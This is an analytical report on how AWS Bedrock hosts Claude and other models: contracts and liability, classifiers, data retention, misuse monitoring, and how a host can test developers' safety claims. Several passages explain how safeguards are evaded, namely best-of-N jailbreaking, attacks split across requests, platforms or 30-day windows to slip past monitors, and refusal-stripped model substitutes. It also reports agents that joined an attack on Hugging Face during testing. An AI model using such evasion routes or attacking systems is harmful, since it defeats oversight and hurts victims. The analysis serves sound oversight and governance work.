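Anthropic's right to suspend a customer is hard to exercise on Bedrock because AWS controls the accounts and the servers. Anthropic doesn't explain in its terms how it would do so. Cohere states in its licence that it may require the host to suspend a customer. AWS isn't a party to that licence, so the licence alone can't bind it, but Cohere presumably has a separate agreement that requires AWS to act. If so, AWS must help at least one developer enforce its rules.

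Developers also need information before they can act. AWS may tell a developer about a customer's use of its model but may not share the customer's content. A later clause, recorded by ConductAtlas, lets AWS tell Anthropic which Anthropic product, such as the programming tool Claude Code, marked a request with identifying data. The stated purpose is to attribute usage to products, so Anthropic wouldn't learn much about misuse this way. Anthropic can instead question the customer, which must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of Claude. Cohere requires customers to immediately report any breach by their users and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting the user off.

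AWS itself sells the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models, but customers accept the licences published by the developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google. AWS still calls the models Third-Party Content, so it doesn't take on the responsibility for them that a customer might expect of a seller. Because the developers aren't the sellers, AWS is probably the main company able to enforce rules on the models' use through Bedrock.

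### What the developer owes the host

The documents above govern customers. A developer that sells through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for other companies' software and services, must also accept AWS's seller terms, which cover anyone who promotes, licenses, sells or provides access to content there. The Service Terms apply the marketplace's buyer rules to models that outside companies sell on Bedrock, so the seller terms probably cover those companies too.

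The main Service Terms require a developer to accept the seller terms, but they don't require the developer to test a model, maintain its safeguards or report a fault to AWS. Any such duty would have to come from the seller terms or from private contracts such as AWS's unpublished collaboration agreement with OpenAI. AWS keeps the right to remove a marketplace product that may break its policies or the law.

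A customer that has a dispute with a seller must settle it with the seller and protect AWS from any related claims. A business that found Claude's safeguards defective would therefore complain to Anthropic, and couldn't use the marketplace rules to make AWS investigate.

AWS may also be able to rely on its published Acceptable Use Policy when a developer rents its servers. The developer is then an AWS customer, and the policy applies unless a private contract replaces it. The policy prohibits the developer from using AWS to break into computers or allowing others to do so. When AWS judges a suspected violation, it may consider the developer's procedures for preventing misuse, which could include its classifiers and monitoring.

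This could matter for Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic now runs newer customers' workspaces on AWS infrastructure. If Anthropic's users repeatedly produced attack tools there, AWS could argue that Anthropic had allowed others to misuse its servers. The argument is weaker for Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. It is also untested, and Anthropic's large private contract for cloud services may contain different rules.

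### Tracing one forbidden request

Suppose a software company builds a programming assistant with Claude on Bedrock. One of its users asks for a program that can break into a hospital's network. Claude refuses, but the user jailbreaks it, obtains the program and attacks the hospital.

The user has no contract with AWS or Anthropic for this request, but may have broken the software company's terms if the company passed the rules on. For example, the software company Hyland's *Third Party* (2026) makes models supplied through Bedrock subject to both the AWS Service Terms and the developer's terms. The attack would probably also be a crime, regardless of these contracts.

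The software company has breached its agreement with AWS, even if it knew nothing about the request. It had to ensure that its end users followed AWS's policies, and this user violated the bans on attacking networks and bypassing safety filters. Even if Claude had refused, the deliberate attempt to bypass its safeguards could have been a violation. The company has presumably breached Anthropic's Usage Policy too, since Anthropic requires both customers and their users to comply with it.

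Once the software company learns what happened, it must immediately suspend the user's access. AWS may suspend the user or the whole company, and may ask what controls the company had. Anthropic may demand information and decide to suspend access, but on Bedrock it would need AWS to carry out the suspension. If the company had used Claude Platform on AWS instead, Anthropic would have processed the request and could have stopped the traffic itself.

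Neither AWS nor Anthropic has clearly breached any obligation. AWS did not promise to detect the request, and Anthropic supplies Claude "as is", without promising that Claude's refusals will always work. How AWS might have learned of the request depends on the monitoring that applies to the particular Claude model.

The hospital has no contractual claim under any of these documents. AWS states that its Customer Agreement gives no rights to outsiders, except people protected by the clauses on defending claims. Anthropic's terms are for the benefit of the parties and their successors. The hospital could still sue under ordinary law, for instance for negligence, or rely on any duties that legislation imposes.

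If the victim sued AWS over the attack, the software company would have to defend AWS and cover its losses. If the victim sued Anthropic, the software company would have to defend Anthropic too, because the claim arose from a violation of the Usage Policy. Neither AWS's nor Anthropic's usual limit on liability applies to these payments, so a small software company could owe far more than it had ever paid for Claude.

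Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that a claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. For customers in the European Union that contract with AWS's Luxembourg company, AWS can't pass on losses to the extent that its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused them. Most other customers have no such exception in the standard agreement, although local law may provide one.

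A publisher whose book Claude had copied would be in a stronger position than the hospital. Anthropic has agreed to pay a judgment against the software company for many such infringements, so the publisher could be paid even if the company had little money. Anthropic and AWS make no equivalent promise for a cyberattack, so if the hospital won damages that the software company couldn't pay, these terms would not require either of them to make up the difference.

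## Who runs the safeguards and watches for misuse on the host's platform?

Several systems on Bedrock might detect or block a request like the one for the hospital attack, though AWS doesn't promise to detect such requests. Anthropic built some of these systems and AWS built the rest, but AWS has to run most of them because Anthropic cannot access the accounts that hold its models.

### Safeguards that come with the model

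Claude's refusal training is in the weights, so AWS doesn't have to install it separately. A jailbreak that works on one copy of the model will probably work on the others too.

Anthropic adds classifiers to its strongest models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos only to a small group of vetted customers.

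If a Fable classifier detects a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. AWS charges only Opus rates for that answer. If the block comes mid-conversation, the customer pays Fable rates for the text before it and Opus rates for the text after it. In June 2026, AWS also described the fallback as a credit that the customer redeems on Opus 4.8, so the customer's own software may have to send the second request.

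The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive. A biology student who sets off a classifier still gets an answer, so Anthropic can use a stricter classifier than if each alarm ended the conversation. Anthropic puts the fallback rate at under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That figure doesn't separate real attempts at misuse from false alarms.

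The fallback also leaves a gap in the records. According to the data rules AWS published in June, Opus's rules applied to the answer from Opus 4.8, so AWS neither kept it nor shared it with Anthropic. A reviewer might see the Fable request that set off the classifier but not Opus's reply.

The classifiers are separate from the weights, so AWS presumably receives them and their updates along with Anthropic's inference software.

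### Safeguards that AWS supplies

AWS's own abuse classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence to prompts and outputs. In early June 2026, AWS reserved the right to run them on its own and other companies' models, including models that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock. It used the scores to look for repeated violations and could share them with the model's developer. A customer whose fine-tuned model failed AWS's tests against the developer's terms might still have to pay for the failed job.

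Customers can add a second filter, Bedrock Guardrails, and configure it themselves. Since April 2026, a company's central security team has been able to apply one set of these filters to all its AWS accounts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) claims that the filters help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in prompts and responses. This is AWS's own best-case figure, so a customer can't assume its settings will do as well. Guardrails can help an honest company control its staff and end users, but a customer who wants to write malicious software could leave them off.

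AWS also checks images for child sexual abuse material. In June it listed classifiers and hash matching as its methods. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. At that time, AWS checked only images that customers submitted. By November, it had extended the check to images that models produce, and it could store and review a flagged image to decide whether it was illegal. AWS may report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects these reports. AWS doesn't limit the check to particular models.

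### Anthropic's rules for partners' platforms

Anthropic depends on its partners to run some of these safeguards for it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has dealt with this unevenly.

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.0 (2024) set a stricter standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required Anthropic to document how such a model would meet the standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ, but it did not bind AWS.

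Anthropic published non-binding plans for meeting this standard in October 2024. The plans had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and rapid responses to newly found jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy page still includes these plans and lists "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among the problems that need more research (Anthropic, 2026). The last two layers work best with a record of past traffic, which AWS did not keep for Claude on Bedrock when it described its monitoring in early June 2026.

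Versions 2.1 and 2.2, from March and May 2025, changed the capability thresholds and the rules on insider threats. Anthropic's summaries of both versions mention no change for partners' platforms.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced most of the earlier policy. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. In the ordinary sense of the term, deployed models include the copies on Bedrock. The summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 mention no separate rule for partners. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps the same main parts.

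One of the safety goals led more directly to a change on Bedrock. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how new data-retention policies could improve its safeguards, and two months later it introduced a category called Covered Models.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines covered models as Claude models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and pose an elevated risk if misused. It lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching versions of Mythos, with the 5.2 models added on 9 November 2026. By default, the operator must keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Anthropic states that "these policies follow the model", so they apply on Bedrock, Google's cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as on its own service.

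### How Bedrock's monitoring changed in 2026

On 3 June 2026, AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated. It stored no prompts or outputs for this purpose, and none of its staff read them. But its Service Terms already allowed it to store them for abuse detection.

Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock on 9 June with very different rules, as Anthropic required 30-day data retention and human review. AWS warned customers that the data it shared with Anthropic would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS withdrew the model three days after it arrived, under a US government directive, so not much traffic can have been collected in this first period.

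The companies had changed the arrangement by 26 July, when Anthropic's help page stated that retained Bedrock data "stays in AWS". AWS's technical reference page *PutAccountDataRetention* still listed only the old sharing option on 31 July, so AWS may have changed its practice before updating all its documentation. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of AWS's announcement, shows that the new option, `aws_review`, was in place by the model's launch on 1 September.

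Under the rules AWS published by October, AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it after the model answers. AWS staff may review traffic that a classifier flags. AWS does not share the stored text with Anthropic.

AWS's documents differ slightly on how much its staff may read. The abuse-detection guide limits human review to flagged traffic, but AWS states in its retention guide that it may review Fable data "on any request". Customers may therefore be giving AWS broader permission than it plans to use. The time limits also differ slightly, since Anthropic requires at least 30 days of storage and AWS promises at most 30.

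For OpenAI's models, by contrast, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and describes the later checks as automated. OpenAI's four open-weight models on Bedrock are exempt from this rule.

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection | Review by AWS staff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Possible |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | None |
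| OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days; eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing | None described |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | Exempt from the rule for OpenAI's other models | None described |

AWS enforces the Fable rule through a setting that each customer controls. `none` forbids storage. `default` allows whatever the model normally requires except human review. `aws_review` lets AWS store prompts and outputs and have its staff read them. The old setting, `provider_data_share`, still works, but AWS now treats it like `aws_review` and sends nothing to the developer.

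A customer can choose a setting for one project or for its whole account in a region, and the project's setting takes priority. AWS checks whether the model accepts that setting. Fable doesn't accept `none` or `default`, so a request under either one returns an error. If a customer chooses `aws_review`, AWS still stores nothing for models that don't require storage, such as Opus 4.8. A customer can also prevent its staff from changing the setting.

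AWS's software checks every request and blocks those from customers who haven't agreed to Anthropic's retention rule, which gives the rule much more force than a clause in an acceptable use policy. But the check only establishes that AWS has permission to store and read the data, so AWS still has to find any misuse.

### What a single request can't reveal

A classifier that examines one request and then discards it can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. If a classifier has a 99% chance of stopping each variation, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Somebody who could see all 300 attempts together would easily recognise the attack.

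AWS could catch some of these attacks without storing any text, by counting how often each account sets off a classifier. An account with 297 blocked requests in an hour would stand out. The system AWS described in June, which looked for patterns in classifier scores, could in principle do this.

Counting alarms can't detect an attack if none of its requests triggers one. An attacker might ask Claude to map a network, then to write a login script, and later to compress a large set of files. A system administrator could have good reasons for each request, and only the sequence suggests theft. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

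Attackers also use stolen login details to get into companies' AI accounts. Each request may look ordinary, so AWS or Anthropic would have to compare the requests with the company's usual activity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites both such thefts and agents that behave destructively on their own as reasons to store traffic and compare it across time and accounts.

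This is a good argument for keeping some records, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic never claimed it was. An attacker who knew the limit could spread the work over more than 30 days.

By the same argument, the rule for OpenAI's models has a weakness. AWS keeps only flagged traffic, so if every step of an attack looks harmless, AWS has no stored text from which to reconstruct it.

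Keeping Fable data inside AWS also makes misuse harder to detect. AWS can compare requests across Bedrock accounts, but an attacker could split the work between Bedrock and Google's cloud. AWS and Google would then each hold only half of it, and Anthropic would have the stored text of neither half. Under the June arrangement, Anthropic could have compared at least the Bedrock traffic with the traffic on its own service.

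### Customers' objections to sharing data

Many companies had chosen Bedrock because the model's developer could not see their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that the Fable launch ended AWS's neutrality and reduced it to "a passthrough". Forrester noted that the new rule overrode customers' existing zero-data-retention agreements, under which the operator stores no prompts or outputs after answering a request.

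Most of the objections InfoQ collected were about legal duties. Anthropic would become a sub-processor, another company that handles a customer's data on its supplier's behalf. A regulated business would have to amend its contracts and reconsider its legal basis for each use. One healthcare customer had the agreement with AWS that US law requires for sharing patient data, but no such agreement with Anthropic. Farris also warned European companies that US authorities might demand stored data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which governs access to data held by US companies. Keeping the data with AWS does not remove that concern, because AWS is also a US company.

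Customers also complained about how AWS introduced the rule. AWS released the new setting at the same time as the models and gave security teams no advance notice. It logged changes to the setting in a separate stream of audit records, so a company that watched only its usual Bedrock records could miss an employee opting in.

By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the conversations it stored. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. These controls reduced the risk of snooping, but they didn't help a hospital or bank that had no legal right to send Anthropic the data.

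Anthropic acknowledged in a report that its data retention policy would "be unpopular" with customers and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. It is also in early testing of a method that would hide prompts and outputs from OpenAI even while its models process them. A customer that disliked Anthropic's monitoring could therefore move to a competitor that kept less data.

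### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store their prompts and outputs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while automated systems search this data for misuse. AWS (2026) described EFS as a joint project with Anthropic.

More than 100 customers advised on the design. Eight members of a risk group for large American financial institutions worked out who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. Help Net Security pointed out that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the wider market.

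Many of these companies already monitored their own staff for misconduct and accepted automated checks on AI, but they objected to outsiders reading drug safety reports or privileged legal documents. Under EFS, their own employees review the alerts, and no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic and AWS offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable for their own internal use until 31 December 2026. The arrangement covers Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and usage rules still apply, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement if a customer misuses it.

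For those customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up the stored records it called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. The risk is smaller than with anonymous users, because Anthropic knows who the customers are and limits what they may do. But large companies' credentials are attractive to thieves, and stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping records.

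On 23 November Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta. It works on Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock, AWS runs the safeguards and the data stays in AWS's environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage.

Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg that Anthropic software run by the cloud company would make occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If a scan finds a possible attack, EFS creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that a Safety Case contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the suspicious conversations, but none of their text. The customer's security team looks up the conversations, decides what happened and reports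 back to Anthropic. Turow said that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data.

This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login details have been stolen wants to know, and its staff can tell an intruder from a colleague more easily than AWS could. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer would be investigating itself. Anthropic would know a case existed and could ask questions or withdraw the arrangement, but it couldn't check the customer's answers against the conversations.

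Anthropic hasn't published how far back the automated search goes, according to Help Net Security's September article. Bloomberg reported that customers must still keep the data for 30 days.

AWS hadn't fully updated its own documents for the beta. On 4 November its abuse-detection guide still described customer-controlled storage as a plan, and said AWS would resume keeping all Fable traffic for up to 30 days once the interim arrangement ended. Customers without EFS remain under that 30-day rule. In October, AWS told customers to ask Anthropic about zero retention for Claude. By 23 November it was referring them to its own account teams or support staff.

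### From a flag to a suspension

Under AWS's published procedure for a suspected violation, a real-time safeguard may block the request first. If it doesn't, a classifier or a later scan flags the request, and for Fable an AWS employee may then read the stored text.

AWS may then email the customer to ask for an explanation. The message goes to the address registered for the AWS account, so AWS tells customers to keep that address current and check it. Its abuse-detection guide includes no deadline for a reply. The email may achieve little if an intruder controls the account or nobody reads the mailbox.

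The last step is suspension. In June this applied to Bedrock as a whole, but by October AWS could also suspend access to a single model. A company could then lose Fable after a suspected cyberattack but keep its customer-service assistant running on an older Claude model.

All of these steps are optional for AWS, and none involves telling the developer. In June, AWS wrote that it could send developers its classifier scores, but it had removed that sentence by October. Anthropic says its enforcement systems apply to all Covered Model traffic, yet on Bedrock it depends on AWS to act.

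AWS gives no figures in the guide for how many requests it flags, how many conversations its staff read, or how many customers it emails or suspends, so an outsider can't tell whether suspensions are routine or rare. The two percentages that the companies do publish don't show how many customers lost access. Anthropic's 5% ceiling is for sessions in which another model takes over, and AWS's 88% is for content that an optional filter may block.

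## Can a host check a developer's safety claims?

AWS can learn a good deal about its customers by watching their requests, but much less about whether Anthropic's statements about Claude's safety are true.

A developer's safety claims can be about how its model behaves, how it developed the model, or what it will do in the future. AWS can test claims about behaviour directly on Bedrock, for example that Fable's classifiers stop dangerous questions about biology. AWS sees little of how Anthropic trained the model, which tests it ran or what it found. AWS can't check a promise, for example that Anthropic will hold back a model it can't make safe, until the time comes for Anthropic to keep it.

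Many claims are also too vague to test. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that others could cleanly confirm or refute. To test a claim that Fable blocks dangerous requests, AWS would need to know which requests count as dangerous and what share of them Anthropic expects to block.

### Testing how the model behaves

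AWS can send its copy of Claude as many prompts as its staff and chips allow. It can test the same version its customers use, and test again whenever Anthropic delivers a new one. It also runs the classifiers, so it could in principle switch them off for a test and measure how much the model's own refusals block without them, which a customer can't do. AWS's unpublished contract with Anthropic may limit such tests.

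Suppose AWS sends 3,000 dangerous requests and Claude handles every one safely. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because AWS may have been lucky. If each request has a chance p of failing and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

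For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, ten million customer requests of the same kind would produce 10,000 failures.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
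| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The last column counts only dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, ten million requests of all kinds include 10,000 dangerous ones, and about ten of those get through at a 0.1% failure rate. One failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The real bound may be higher than the formula gives. If AWS wrote 100 requests and had software reword each one 30 times, it might learn little more from the 3,000 tests than from the original 100, and the bound for 100 tests is 3%. If the software that grades the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles.

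Attackers are a more serious problem because the formula is valid only if AWS draws its tests at random from the same population as the requests it will later receive. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the safeguards. AWS would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it with 3,000 random tests. An attacker would search for that phrasing and, after finding it, could reuse it and share it with others, for whom the safeguards would fail nearly every time. Random testing can therefore estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong, but it is of little use for estimating the risk from deliberate misuse.

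Red-teamers search for weaknesses as attackers do, so they provide better evidence about deliberate misuse, although nobody can turn their results into a failure rate. Outside testers can quickly disprove a claim about a model's behaviour by finding a jailbreak, but they can never fully confirm such a claim, because a failed attempt shows only that one team didn't find a weakness in the time it had. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the head of red-teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced on the day Fable 5 came out that his team had jailbroken it within a few hours of getting access. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in the same model at about the same time.

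Training can also make a test unreliable. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. AWS could reduce this risk by writing its own questions and keeping them private. Anthropic wouldn't see the questions on Bedrock because it can't read the logs there.

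### How the developer built and tested the model

AWS holds a copy of Claude's weights, but it can't reliably tell from them which documents Anthropic used in training, which tests Anthropic ran or which results Anthropic left out of its reports. For that information, AWS has to rely on what Anthropic publishes or shares privately.

Anthropic publishes only a general description of its training data. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the description for Claude 4, which lists public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic generated itself. AWS couldn't use that list to check whether Anthropic had removed, for example, detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

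AWS could also find the safeguards working on Bedrock while they were missing elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people converse with models to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. AWS couldn't have discovered this by testing Claude on Bedrock, because the gap was on platforms AWS didn't run.

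Anthropic's published reports can be less candid than its private ones. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called a speedup of more than 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on METR's work.

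The difference mattered for judging how close Anthropic was to one of its own safety thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. AWS would have had little reason to suspect this from the public version.

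### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's staff may use a model for months before any host receives it, and some models never leave the company. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, all three were still unreleased in early November. Anthropic's staff used internal models to help develop better ones.

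AWS had no copy of these models on Bedrock to test, even if Anthropic trained them on Amazon's chips. When Anthropic announced its expanded agreement with Amazon in April, it did not mention any right for Amazon to inspect a training run or examine a model before release.

Incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do harm during development. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's investigators found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 September, METR published written testimony to the US Senate by its president, Chris Painter, on the incident and similar risks across the industry. Cotra noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents that year.

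A host that tests models only when they enter its catalogue would be too late to prevent this kind of harm. If the developer rents the host's servers, the host might notice attack traffic leaving its network, but only after the attack had started.

### Checking promises about the future

A host can at least write down in advance what would count as a developer keeping a promise. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company planned to publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. He also promised new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices. AWS can easily check whether Anthropic has published the analysis, but to judge whether Anthropic's practices have improved, it would have to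 know how they worked before.

A promise to slow down would be harder to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. If Anthropic firmly committed to doing so, AWS might try to verify it from how much computing power Anthropic rented.

METR's evidence suggests that a host relying on billing records could miss a speedup in a developer's AI progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in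 its own research. AWS would therefore have seen little sign of the speedup in its billing records.

### Testers with more access than a host

AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments. Unlike AWS, they have no sales to lose if a model fails, and they can consult government experts whose knowledge of weapons or hacking may be secret. But the same statistical limits apply when they test a model's answers, and like AWS, they generally need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

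Independent evaluators don't always get more access than a host. Before Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it over ten business days through an API, which lets other software send prompts to the model. METR used five tasks to judge how far the model could speed up AI research. It stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the work before METR approved the final text. AWS can test a model on Bedrock for much longer, although it may not receive the model as early.

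METR has gained much deeper access in other projects. For its 2025 review of a pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

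On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly matching the access of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the terms exclude customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they hide.

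Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

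METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed, which was separate from this arrangement, shows how access can help an evaluator without helping the public much. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

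Amazon trains its own Nova models, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to refuse AWS the evidence it showed METR. A separate testing team at AWS might ease that concern if it were barred from sharing what it learned with the Nova team.

An evaluator with internal access can also get a developer to correct its claims. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an original and an updated review. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines the updated review described.

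Evaluators' independence has limits too. Experts have criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for choosing their own reviewers, according to CNA. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free access to their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. Amazon has a far larger conflict of interest because it is both an investor and a reseller.

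*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, found that most outside assessments relied on public information and products. When an assessment used private information, the developer could strongly influence its timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which outsiders would verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep, secure access to its private information.

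### Does the host serve the model it advertises?

Customers and developers also have to trust the host. When a bank selects Claude Opus 5.5 on Bedrock, the text of the answer doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 wrote it, and Anthropic can't look inside the Bedrock account to check.

A host could dishonestly save money by running a cheaper model or a compressed copy, or it could leave an old version running by mistake. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found silent model substitutions on some commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests to other companies' models.

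An auditor can look for model substitution by sending the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers statistically. Some tests compare wording, while others look for a model's habitual mistakes. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model uses when several would do the same job, and reports that its test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models examined.

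These tests can report a model substitution when the host has made none. Lu and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, for example with different system prompts (standing instructions that the operator adds) or with its reasoning mode switched off. Each of the six existing tests they applied, including AgentProv, wrongly reported a substitution in at least one configuration. Three did so in every audit of the services with reasoning switched off.

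Lu and colleagues also tried their own measurements against a single default configuration, and more testing led to more false accusations. On the open-weight models, the average rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they increased the testing from one batch of tasks to four. With more data, the test became better at detecting a harmless difference in settings and flagged it as a different model.

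CertClaim, a method from Lu and colleagues, starts with a list of every configuration the host may use. The auditor runs coding tasks on a trusted copy of the model in each configuration and also sends tasks to the host's service. The auditor accepts the host's claim only if a single permitted configuration is consistent with all the results. Lu and colleagues report an average score above 0.99 for telling substitutes from the real model, compared with less than 0.77 for every earlier method, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers tested their own method and reported the results in a preprint, so other teams still need to repeat them.

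The most important substitute for safety in the study was a version of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed. It behaved almost exactly like the original on coding tasks, so a customer who checked only the quality of the code would probably not have noticed the change. CertClaim detected the altered version. One established test scored 0.37 on its hardest substitute for Qwen3.5-27B, even after Lu and colleagues adjusted the test to allow for the legitimate configurations.

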